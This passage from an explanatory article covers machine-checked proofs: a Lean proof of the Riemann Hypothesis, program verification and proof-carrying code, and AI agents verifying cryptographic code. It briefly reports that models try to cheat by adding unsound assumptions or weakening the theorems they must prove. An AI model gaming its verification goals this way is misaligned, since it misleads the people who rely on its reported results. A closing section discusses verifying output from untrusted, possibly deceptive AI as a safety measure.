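Three hours is acceptable, but few computers have 2.9 TB of memory. The official kernel is also limited to one thread. Compiling is worse, because at the rate of 17.4 million lines in 21 hours, a billion lines would take about 50 days.

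De Moura wants binary export formats and incremental checking. The current export is a text file that general-purpose compression reduces to an eighth of its size, so much of it is repetition that a better format could avoid. With a binary format, the checker would also not have to convert text back into expressions. Incremental checking would let a checker reuse earlier results and check only what has changed. At present, adding one theorem to a billion-line library would mean exporting and checking everything again.

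Incremental checking also requires people to trust that nobody has altered the checker's stored verdicts and that the checker recognizes every result a change affects. Sutherland's files come with cryptographic fingerprints, which let others confirm that they have the same export. A checker could use similar fingerprints to recognize parts it has already accepted.

None of these remedies reduces the number of definitions that people have to read. A library of a billion lines could contain millions of them, and whenever a new theorem uses unfamiliar concepts, someone has to check that the concepts' definitions match their names.

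### What an unread proof is worth

Alpöge initially gave length as his reason for not publishing a paper. In his note, he wrote that a prose version drafted with Claude was over 250,000 pages long. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, said this length surprised him more than the claim to have proved the hypothesis. On 23 November, Alpöge admitted on X that the number was a joke. He explained that he had not wanted to attach a badly written text to this problem and did not think he could produce a readable one.

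*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) then reported that the paper really has 60,000 pages. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*, that number comes from another of Alpöge's jokes, about a different project. Neither number measures the length of the proof.

However, the argument is not well understood. Alpöge wrote that he was releasing it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics" (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing*, 2026). Landymore writes that many mathematicians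 doubt that such proofs are useful, because they hope to learn more from a proof than that the theorem is true.

Knowing that a theorem is true can be very useful even without understanding why. Results that assumed the Riemann Hypothesis no longer need the assumption, and other Lean proofs can use the theorem by name. Volunteers combined it with an existing formal proof to obtain Robin's inequality, which states that for every n above 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than e^γ × n × log log n, where γ is about 0.577. The combined result passed a full comparator run.

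Someone who wants to adapt the method to a new problem needs more than a theorem's name. On 29 November, Axiom announced an extension to zeta functions of certain other number systems, so people can apparently build on the method before they fully understand it. But the extension assumes three outside theorems as axioms, and someone still has to confirm that these axioms match the published theorems.

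People began trying to explain the original argument within days. Rubinstein wrote an account with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 22 November version is 265 pages long but leaves several intermediate results without a readable proof. The rh-lean-roadmap project has published an exposition of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki has published one of 1,155 pages. AI did much of the work on both, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full by the start of December.

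Such an exposition can contain mistakes even if the Lean proof is correct. The kernel doesn't check the prose, so people have to compare it with the code or check its reasoning as they would for any informal proof. At worst, they could accept a plausible but faulty explanation of a true theorem. The formal proof helps them look for such mistakes, because every correct step in the explanation should have a counterpart that they can test in Lean.

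Alpöge expects the argument to become much simpler. He believes the Riemann Hypothesis should have a fairly simple proof, and that the difficult parts of this one may be a sign that mathematicians still lack the right framework. The rewrite to 76,000 lines is consistent with this, but a shorter formal proof is not necessarily easier to understand. No mathematician had read the shorter version in full when it appeared.

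The Clay Mathematics Institute requires more than a formal proof for its million-dollar prize. The solution must be published in a qualifying outlet, then undergo at least two years of scrutiny and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) noted that the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" but told the BBC that the institute had not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize, since the rules date from "a pre-AI era". By early December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account, so the two-year period had apparently not begun.

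## Proofs that code is correct

To prove that a program is correct, we need a mathematical description of what it does and a specification, which is a formal statement of what it is meant to do. The proof shows that the program, as described, meets the specification, and a kernel can check this proof the same way it checks one about prime numbers.

### From a program to a formula

Here is a five-line function, adapted from an example that Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, use:

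```
fn reduce(x: u64) -> u64 {
    let t = (x * 1290168) >> 32;
    let r = x - t * 3329;
    r
}
```

It computes the remainder when x is divided by 3329, a prime that one encryption standard uses, but avoids a division instruction. The operation `>> 32` divides by 2³² and rounds down. Since 1,290,168 is 2³²/3329 rounded up, t should be x/3329 rounded down.

The specification consists of a precondition, which the caller must guarantee, and a postcondition, which the function must then achieve:

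- Precondition: x is less than 2 × 3329, or 6,658.
- Postcondition: the function finishes without an error and returns the remainder of x on division by 3329.

A number of type u64 has 64 bits, so a result that is negative or at least 2⁶⁴ counts as an error. Going through the function line by line gives four formulas to prove for every x below 6,658:

1. x × 1,290,168 < 2⁶⁴
2. t × 3329 < 2⁶⁴
3. t × 3329 ≤ x
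4. x − t × 3329 = x mod 3329

These ordinary statements about whole numbers are the function's verification conditions. The first two hold because the numbers are far too small to overflow. The others follow from the fact that 3329 × 1,290,168 = 2³² + 1,976. If x is below 3329, then x × 1,290,168 is below 2³², so t is 0 and the function correctly returns x. If x is between 3329 and 6,657, the product is at least 2³² but less than 2 × 2³², so t is 1 and the function correctly returns x − 3329.

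Ho and colleagues' Lean proof takes two lines, because one tactic collects the conditions and another proves the arithmetic. A proof about a larger function that calls `reduce` can use this theorem instead of reasoning about the body of `reduce`, but it must show that the argument is below 6,658. Without a precondition, the theorem would be false. The function first fails at x = 2,173,836, where t is 653 and t × 3329 is one more than x.

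We could test `reduce` on all 6,658 permitted inputs. But a function with two unrestricted 64-bit inputs has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ combinations, so only a proof can cover them all.

A program may repeat a loop any number of times, so we cannot just follow it line by line. Instead, someone supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds at the start of every pass. For a loop that adds up a list, the invariant could be that the running total plus the sum of the remaining elements equals the sum of the whole list. The verification conditions require that the invariant hold before the first pass, that each pass preserve it, and that it imply the postcondition when the loop ends.

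### Code that carries its proof

Suppose a computer receives machine code from a stranger. A digital signature can show who wrote the code, but even a trusted author makes mistakes. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), proposed that the producer send a proof of safety along with the code:

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, which gives a condition for every potentially dangerous operation and the rules that proofs may use.
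2. The producer compiles the program, generates its verification conditions and proves them. It then sends the machine code, the proof and any loop invariants.
3. The consumer generates the verification conditions again from the code it received.
4. A checker confirms that the proof establishes exactly these conditions.
5. The consumer runs the code as often as it likes, with no further safety checks.

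Because the consumer generates the conditions itself, a proof about some other program is not enough. If someone alters the code in transit, the old proof will usually fail, but the altered code is also safe if the proof still passes.

In a later textbook chapter with the same title, Necula uses machine code that adds up a list. The number 0 represents an empty list. Any other list is the address of two words in memory, which hold an element and the rest of the list. Suppose the code has checked that the register r is not 0 and now reads the memory at r. The policy demands a proof that r is a valid address, and three rules provide it:

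- r holds a list and is not 0, so it points to an element followed by another list.
- Therefore r points to an element.
- Therefore r is a valid address.

If the code skipped the test for 0, the first of these rules would not apply, and the consumer would reject the program. The policy for a real language is longer. Necula's system for Java has about 150 rules.

The consumer has to trust the policy, the program that generates the conditions, and the checker, but not the producer, the compiler, or the program that found the proof. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* warns that a bug in the checker can be a security hole in the whole system.

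The early proofs were larger than the code. For example, the proofs for network packet filters, small programs that decide which data a computer accepts, were about three times as large as the code. A complete file took about 400 to 1,200 bytes.

*Oracle-Based Checking of Untrusted Software* (Necula, 2001) describes a way to send much less. The checker builds the proof itself, working backwards from the condition. Where several rules could apply, it reads the choice from a string of bits called an oracle. A choice among four rules takes two bits, and a step where only one rule fits takes none. In the list example, only one of the policy's own rules can establish that an address is valid.

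Necula and Rahul measured oracles for the type safety of compiled Java programs. On average, an oracle was 12% the size of the code and 30 times smaller than the earlier proofs. Those proofs were therefore about 3.6 times the size of the code.

An oracle leaves out most of the proof but records the choices of which rule to apply. The checker has to reconstruct every formula, but it never has to try a rule and backtrack. A DRAT certificate leaves out these choices as well, so its checker has to search. Oracles work best for properties with predictable proofs, such as type safety. If a proof depends on an ingenious lemma, the producer still has to state the lemma explicitly.

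### Prove once, check every time, or trust a solver

In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof in Isabelle/HOL that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program had about 8,700 lines of C and the proof about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of code. A proof like this covers every possible run, so nobody has to check individual results. But the seL4 proof covered only the C code, so users still had to trust the C compiler, some assembly code and the hardware. When programmers change the code, someone may also have to repair the proof.

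A certifying algorithm gives evidence for each answer instead. For example, a program that computes the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 can return 18 together with the equation 18 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. We can check that 18 divides both numbers, and the equation shows that every common divisor also divides 18, so none is larger. SAT solvers that write certificates work the same way. Users have to trust the checker and the argument that the evidence is sufficient, but not the program. But if the program is wrong, they find out only when it runs, and then they have no answer.

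Translation validation does this for compilers. After each compilation, a tool tries to prove that the output behaves like the source code. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein used this method to show that seL4's machine code matches its C code, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. Their check relied on automated solvers, which could be wrong.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus normally accept a solver's result without checking it. The programmer writes specifications and loop invariants next to the code. The tool uses the solver z3 to search for an input that violates a verification condition, and accepts the code if z3 returns "unsatisfiable". The programmer doesn't have to write most of the proof, but z3 usually doesn't produce one either.

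| Method | What has to be repeated | What users trust besides the specification and hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the program once | proof repairs after changes to the code | proof checker, model of the language, compiler |
| Check each answer | one check per run | checker, argument that the evidence is sufficient |
| Validate each compilation | one check per compilation | validator, models of both languages |
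| Trust a solver | solver runs after changes to the code | solver, translation into queries, compiler |

z3 does make mistakes. Philipp gives an example about a set B that contains 0 and whose elements all come from {0, 1, 2, 3}. The union of B with itself must have four elements. B = {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies all of this, but z3 answers "unsatisfiable" in its default configuration. Verus never sends z3 this kind of formula, so the mistake does not affect its verdicts.

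### How far solver proofs can be checked

The certificates that Philipp added to z3 combine LRAT-style hints with steps for other kinds of reasoning. If a query contains "a = b", "p(a)" and "not p(b)", the certificate adds the clause "not a = b, or not p(a), or p(b)", with the name of the equality rule that justifies it. Unit propagation then finds the contradiction. For linear arithmetic, the certificate lists a multiplier for each inequality, so the checker only has to multiply and add. For instance, adding x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 2 gives x + y ≥ 5, which contradicts x + y ≤ 4.

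Checking all 3,726 queries from Philipp's 20 packages took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 for Verus itself. The ratio varies widely between packages. For the one with the most queries, verification took 75 seconds and checking took 545, while for another they took 1,291 and 743. These times are rough because other programs were running on the same laptop. The packages were also all his own, and the format covers only what they needed, so it does not yet support queries about strings, for example.

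A certificate shows that z3's answer to a query is right, but not that Verus generated the right query. Philipp therefore also applies translation validation to the last stage of Verus's translation. His validator recomputes the verification condition and compares it with the query that z3 received. Four of six reviews of the mathematical model behind the validator found errors. One reviewer constructed a false query that passed every check, because two of the project's programs read the same text differently.

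Philipp does not validate the earlier stages of the translation, and he knows of three bugs in them. Each lets an ordinary program "prove" something false. In these cases the query that z3 receives is unsatisfiable, so z3's answer is correct and the certificate passes.

Another option is to build a similar tool inside a proof assistant, whose kernel then checks the result. Slides by the Lean team describe Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier that runs in Lean. It used to be about three times slower than Dafny, but in preliminary tests a new version was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks. If others confirm these results, a smaller trusted base doesn't have to make verification slower.

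### Verified code written by AI

In 2025 language models could often write correct programs but could rarely prove them correct in Lean. On VERINA, a collection of 189 tasks by Zhe Ye and colleagues, the best general-purpose model found fewer than 5% of the proofs with one attempt at each. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues asked models to write both code and proofs for more than 12,000 specifications. The models succeeded on 27% of the problems in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny. The comparison is rough because the three sets of problems differ, but we would expect this order, since Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to a solver.

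By 2026, agents were writing proofs for whole libraries. Ho and colleagues used them to verify Rust code from SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and Azure Linux. Their method has three parts:

- People, with help from AI, transcribe each published standard into Lean, line by line where possible.
- Aeneas and a companion tool translate the Rust code into Lean functions.
- Agents prove that these functions meet the specification, and Lean's kernel checks the proofs.

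The programmers do not have to rewrite their code to make it easier to verify. The table gives the number of lines:

| Algorithm | Specification | Rust code | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-3 (hashing) | 140 | 1,741 | 10,823 |
| ML-KEM (key exchange) | 308 | 2,349 | 25,389 |
| ML-DSA (signatures) | 500 | 3,352 | 35,006 |
| All components | 2,827 | 16,680 | 124,777 |

SHA-3 and ML-KEM are in use, while ML-DSA and several other components are experimental. The project has 237,160 lines of Lean, including lemmas, definitions and automatically generated code, or 14 for every line of Rust. This is fewer than seL4's 23, but Rust's rules already exclude many memory errors that a proof about C has to rule out.

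The agents' proofs cost a few dollars per line of Rust. At three dollars a line, proofs for all 16,680 lines would cost about $50,000. An early part of ML-KEM took the team six months to verify. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalize, implement and verify an additional algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. Both the agents and the tools had improved, so the difference in time does not measure the effect of AI alone. Of three models tested on seven hard proofs, only Claude Opus 5 finished each proof in a single session. It was 2.8 times faster than Opus 4.8 and cost 40% as much.

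Verified code can also be fast. The Rust version of SHA-3 is 8% faster than SymCrypt's C version. However, the experimental code for SHA-2, an older family of hash functions, is about 40% slower in some variants.

The proofs also uncovered bugs, including one in code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that SymCrypt does not yet ship. A function compares two lists of 16-bit numbers and should return 255 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. It combines all the differences into a number d, which is 0 only if the lists are equal. It then subtracts 1 from d in 32-bit arithmetic, drops the lowest 8 bits and returns the next 8.

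If d is 0, the subtraction wraps around to 2³² − 1 and the result is 255, as it should be. But if d is 65,535, the result is also 255. Long random lists almost always produce this value of d, so the function would report that they are equal. Dropping 16 bits instead of 8 fixes the problem. The comparison decides whether the program should reject a message, so the mistake could have revealed information about a secret.

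A failed proof also exposed a bug in SHA-3 that produced some wrong bytes when a program requested output in several pieces. SymCrypt's developers found the same bug independently by comparing the outputs of different implementations.

According to the Lean team's slides, Ilya Sergey verified part of the Move programming language in Lean with Claude's help. The work took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI, and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. Claude handled the routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight.

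### What a valid proof misses

AI agents also converted the compression library zlib to Lean. Their version, lean-zip, comes with a theorem that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. This theorem would also hold if the compression and decompression functions both returned their input unchanged. It does not require the compressed file to be smaller, or other programs to be able to read it. The agents also ran zlib's test suite to check the program's behavior.

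Necula's policy for the list program is weaker still. It requires the program to respect the layout of memory but allows any number as the result, so a function that always returned 7 would pass. This is reasonable for a safety policy, but a proof that the program meets it doesn't show that the sum is right.

The theorem about FrodoKEM's comparison does not cover running time, so a version that stopped at the first difference would also satisfy it. The actual function examines every number even after finding a difference, because an attacker could otherwise learn from the running time where the lists differ. Ho and colleagues do not prove anything about such leaks. SymCrypt's developers look for them with separate tests on the compiled program.

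A specification can also be wrong, even if it follows a published standard. Philipp found a misplaced parenthesis in the standard for solver queries, and a floating-point definition that, read literally, disagreed with z3 on 12,867 inputs. Ho and colleagues run their specifications on official test data and prove general properties of the specifications, such as that decryption reverses encryption. A transcription error would probably make one of these checks fail, but an omission might not.

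Agents have an incentive to change what they have to prove. Ho and colleagues report that models still try to cheat by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goal, so people have to review the theorem statements.

Even with the right specification, a program can fail because of the software underneath it. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described an attempt to break lean-zip. A Claude agent received the code without its theorems or documentation, so it did not know that anyone had verified it. The agent spent about 19 hours running 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs.

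In more than 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere. lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified, could crash when a file's stated size was impossibly large. The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime. When the runtime calculated how much memory to reserve, the number could overflow and become very small. The program could then write past the end of the reserved memory, which attackers can sometimes exploit to take control of a program.

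The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point. It did not make the theorem about lean-zip false, because the theorem is about the functions as Lean defines them, and those definitions do not include the runtime's memory management. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), the developers fixed the bug on 14 April, in version 4.29.1. They also added checks to related calculations, so that a future overflow should stop the program instead of corrupting its memory.

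kirancodes.me compares this with earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler. They found no bugs in its verified optimizations but did find some in its unverified front end. In both cases, the proofs worked where people had applied them. SymCrypt's trusted base has similar gaps. It includes the Rust compiler, the tools that translate Rust into Lean, and two tactics that run compiled code. It also includes descriptions of 133 low-level operations, most of them processor instructions, and 11 of these descriptions are axioms.

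### Accepting code from an untrusted AI

Proof-carrying code does not depend on who wrote the program, so the producer could be an untrusted AI system. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that people should use powerful AI to find programs and proofs, and run only what a simple checker accepts. An AI cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement, however capable or deceptive it is.

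In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and co-authors extend the argument to systems that act in the physical world. Their approach needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier confirms that the AI's actions meet the specification as long as the world behaves like the model.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to write such specifications. SymCrypt's developers could start from published standards that define every step of an algorithm, but no comparable document defines "does not harm people". Andrew Dickson adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about models, and that our models of systems such as the human body are far too crude to support strong guarantees. An AI could therefore supply a valid proof and still cause harm that the model leaves out.

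Dalrymple and co-authors reply that a model can be cautious and include uncertainty. A verifier could then prove an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. This makes the model easier to build, but someone still has to show that its uncertainty is wide enough to include what really happens. AI could also help write specifications. It did in the SymCrypt project, but experts still had to design and review them, even though the standards already existed.

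A more modest reply is to demand proofs of narrower properties. A policy that lets a program read one file and send nothing over the network requires no theory of human welfare. It also restricts what the program can do for any purpose, including ones the policy's author never imagined. A specification of correct output may lack this advantage, because a program can give the right answer and also do something harmful. The runtime bug shows that even a narrow guarantee depends on the software below it, but engineers know how to find and fix faults of that kind.

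This narrower argument applies to code that people can specify, not to a neural network whose behavior depends on billions of learned numbers. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest extracting what a network has learned into ordinary code and verifying that code instead, but nobody has shown how to do this for large language models.

Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation is also working on conventional software. With the messaging service Signal and the Lean FRO, it launched Signal Shot, a project to verify Signal's encryption protocol and the Rust code that implements it. The Lean FRO's *About* dates the project's announcement to April 2026.
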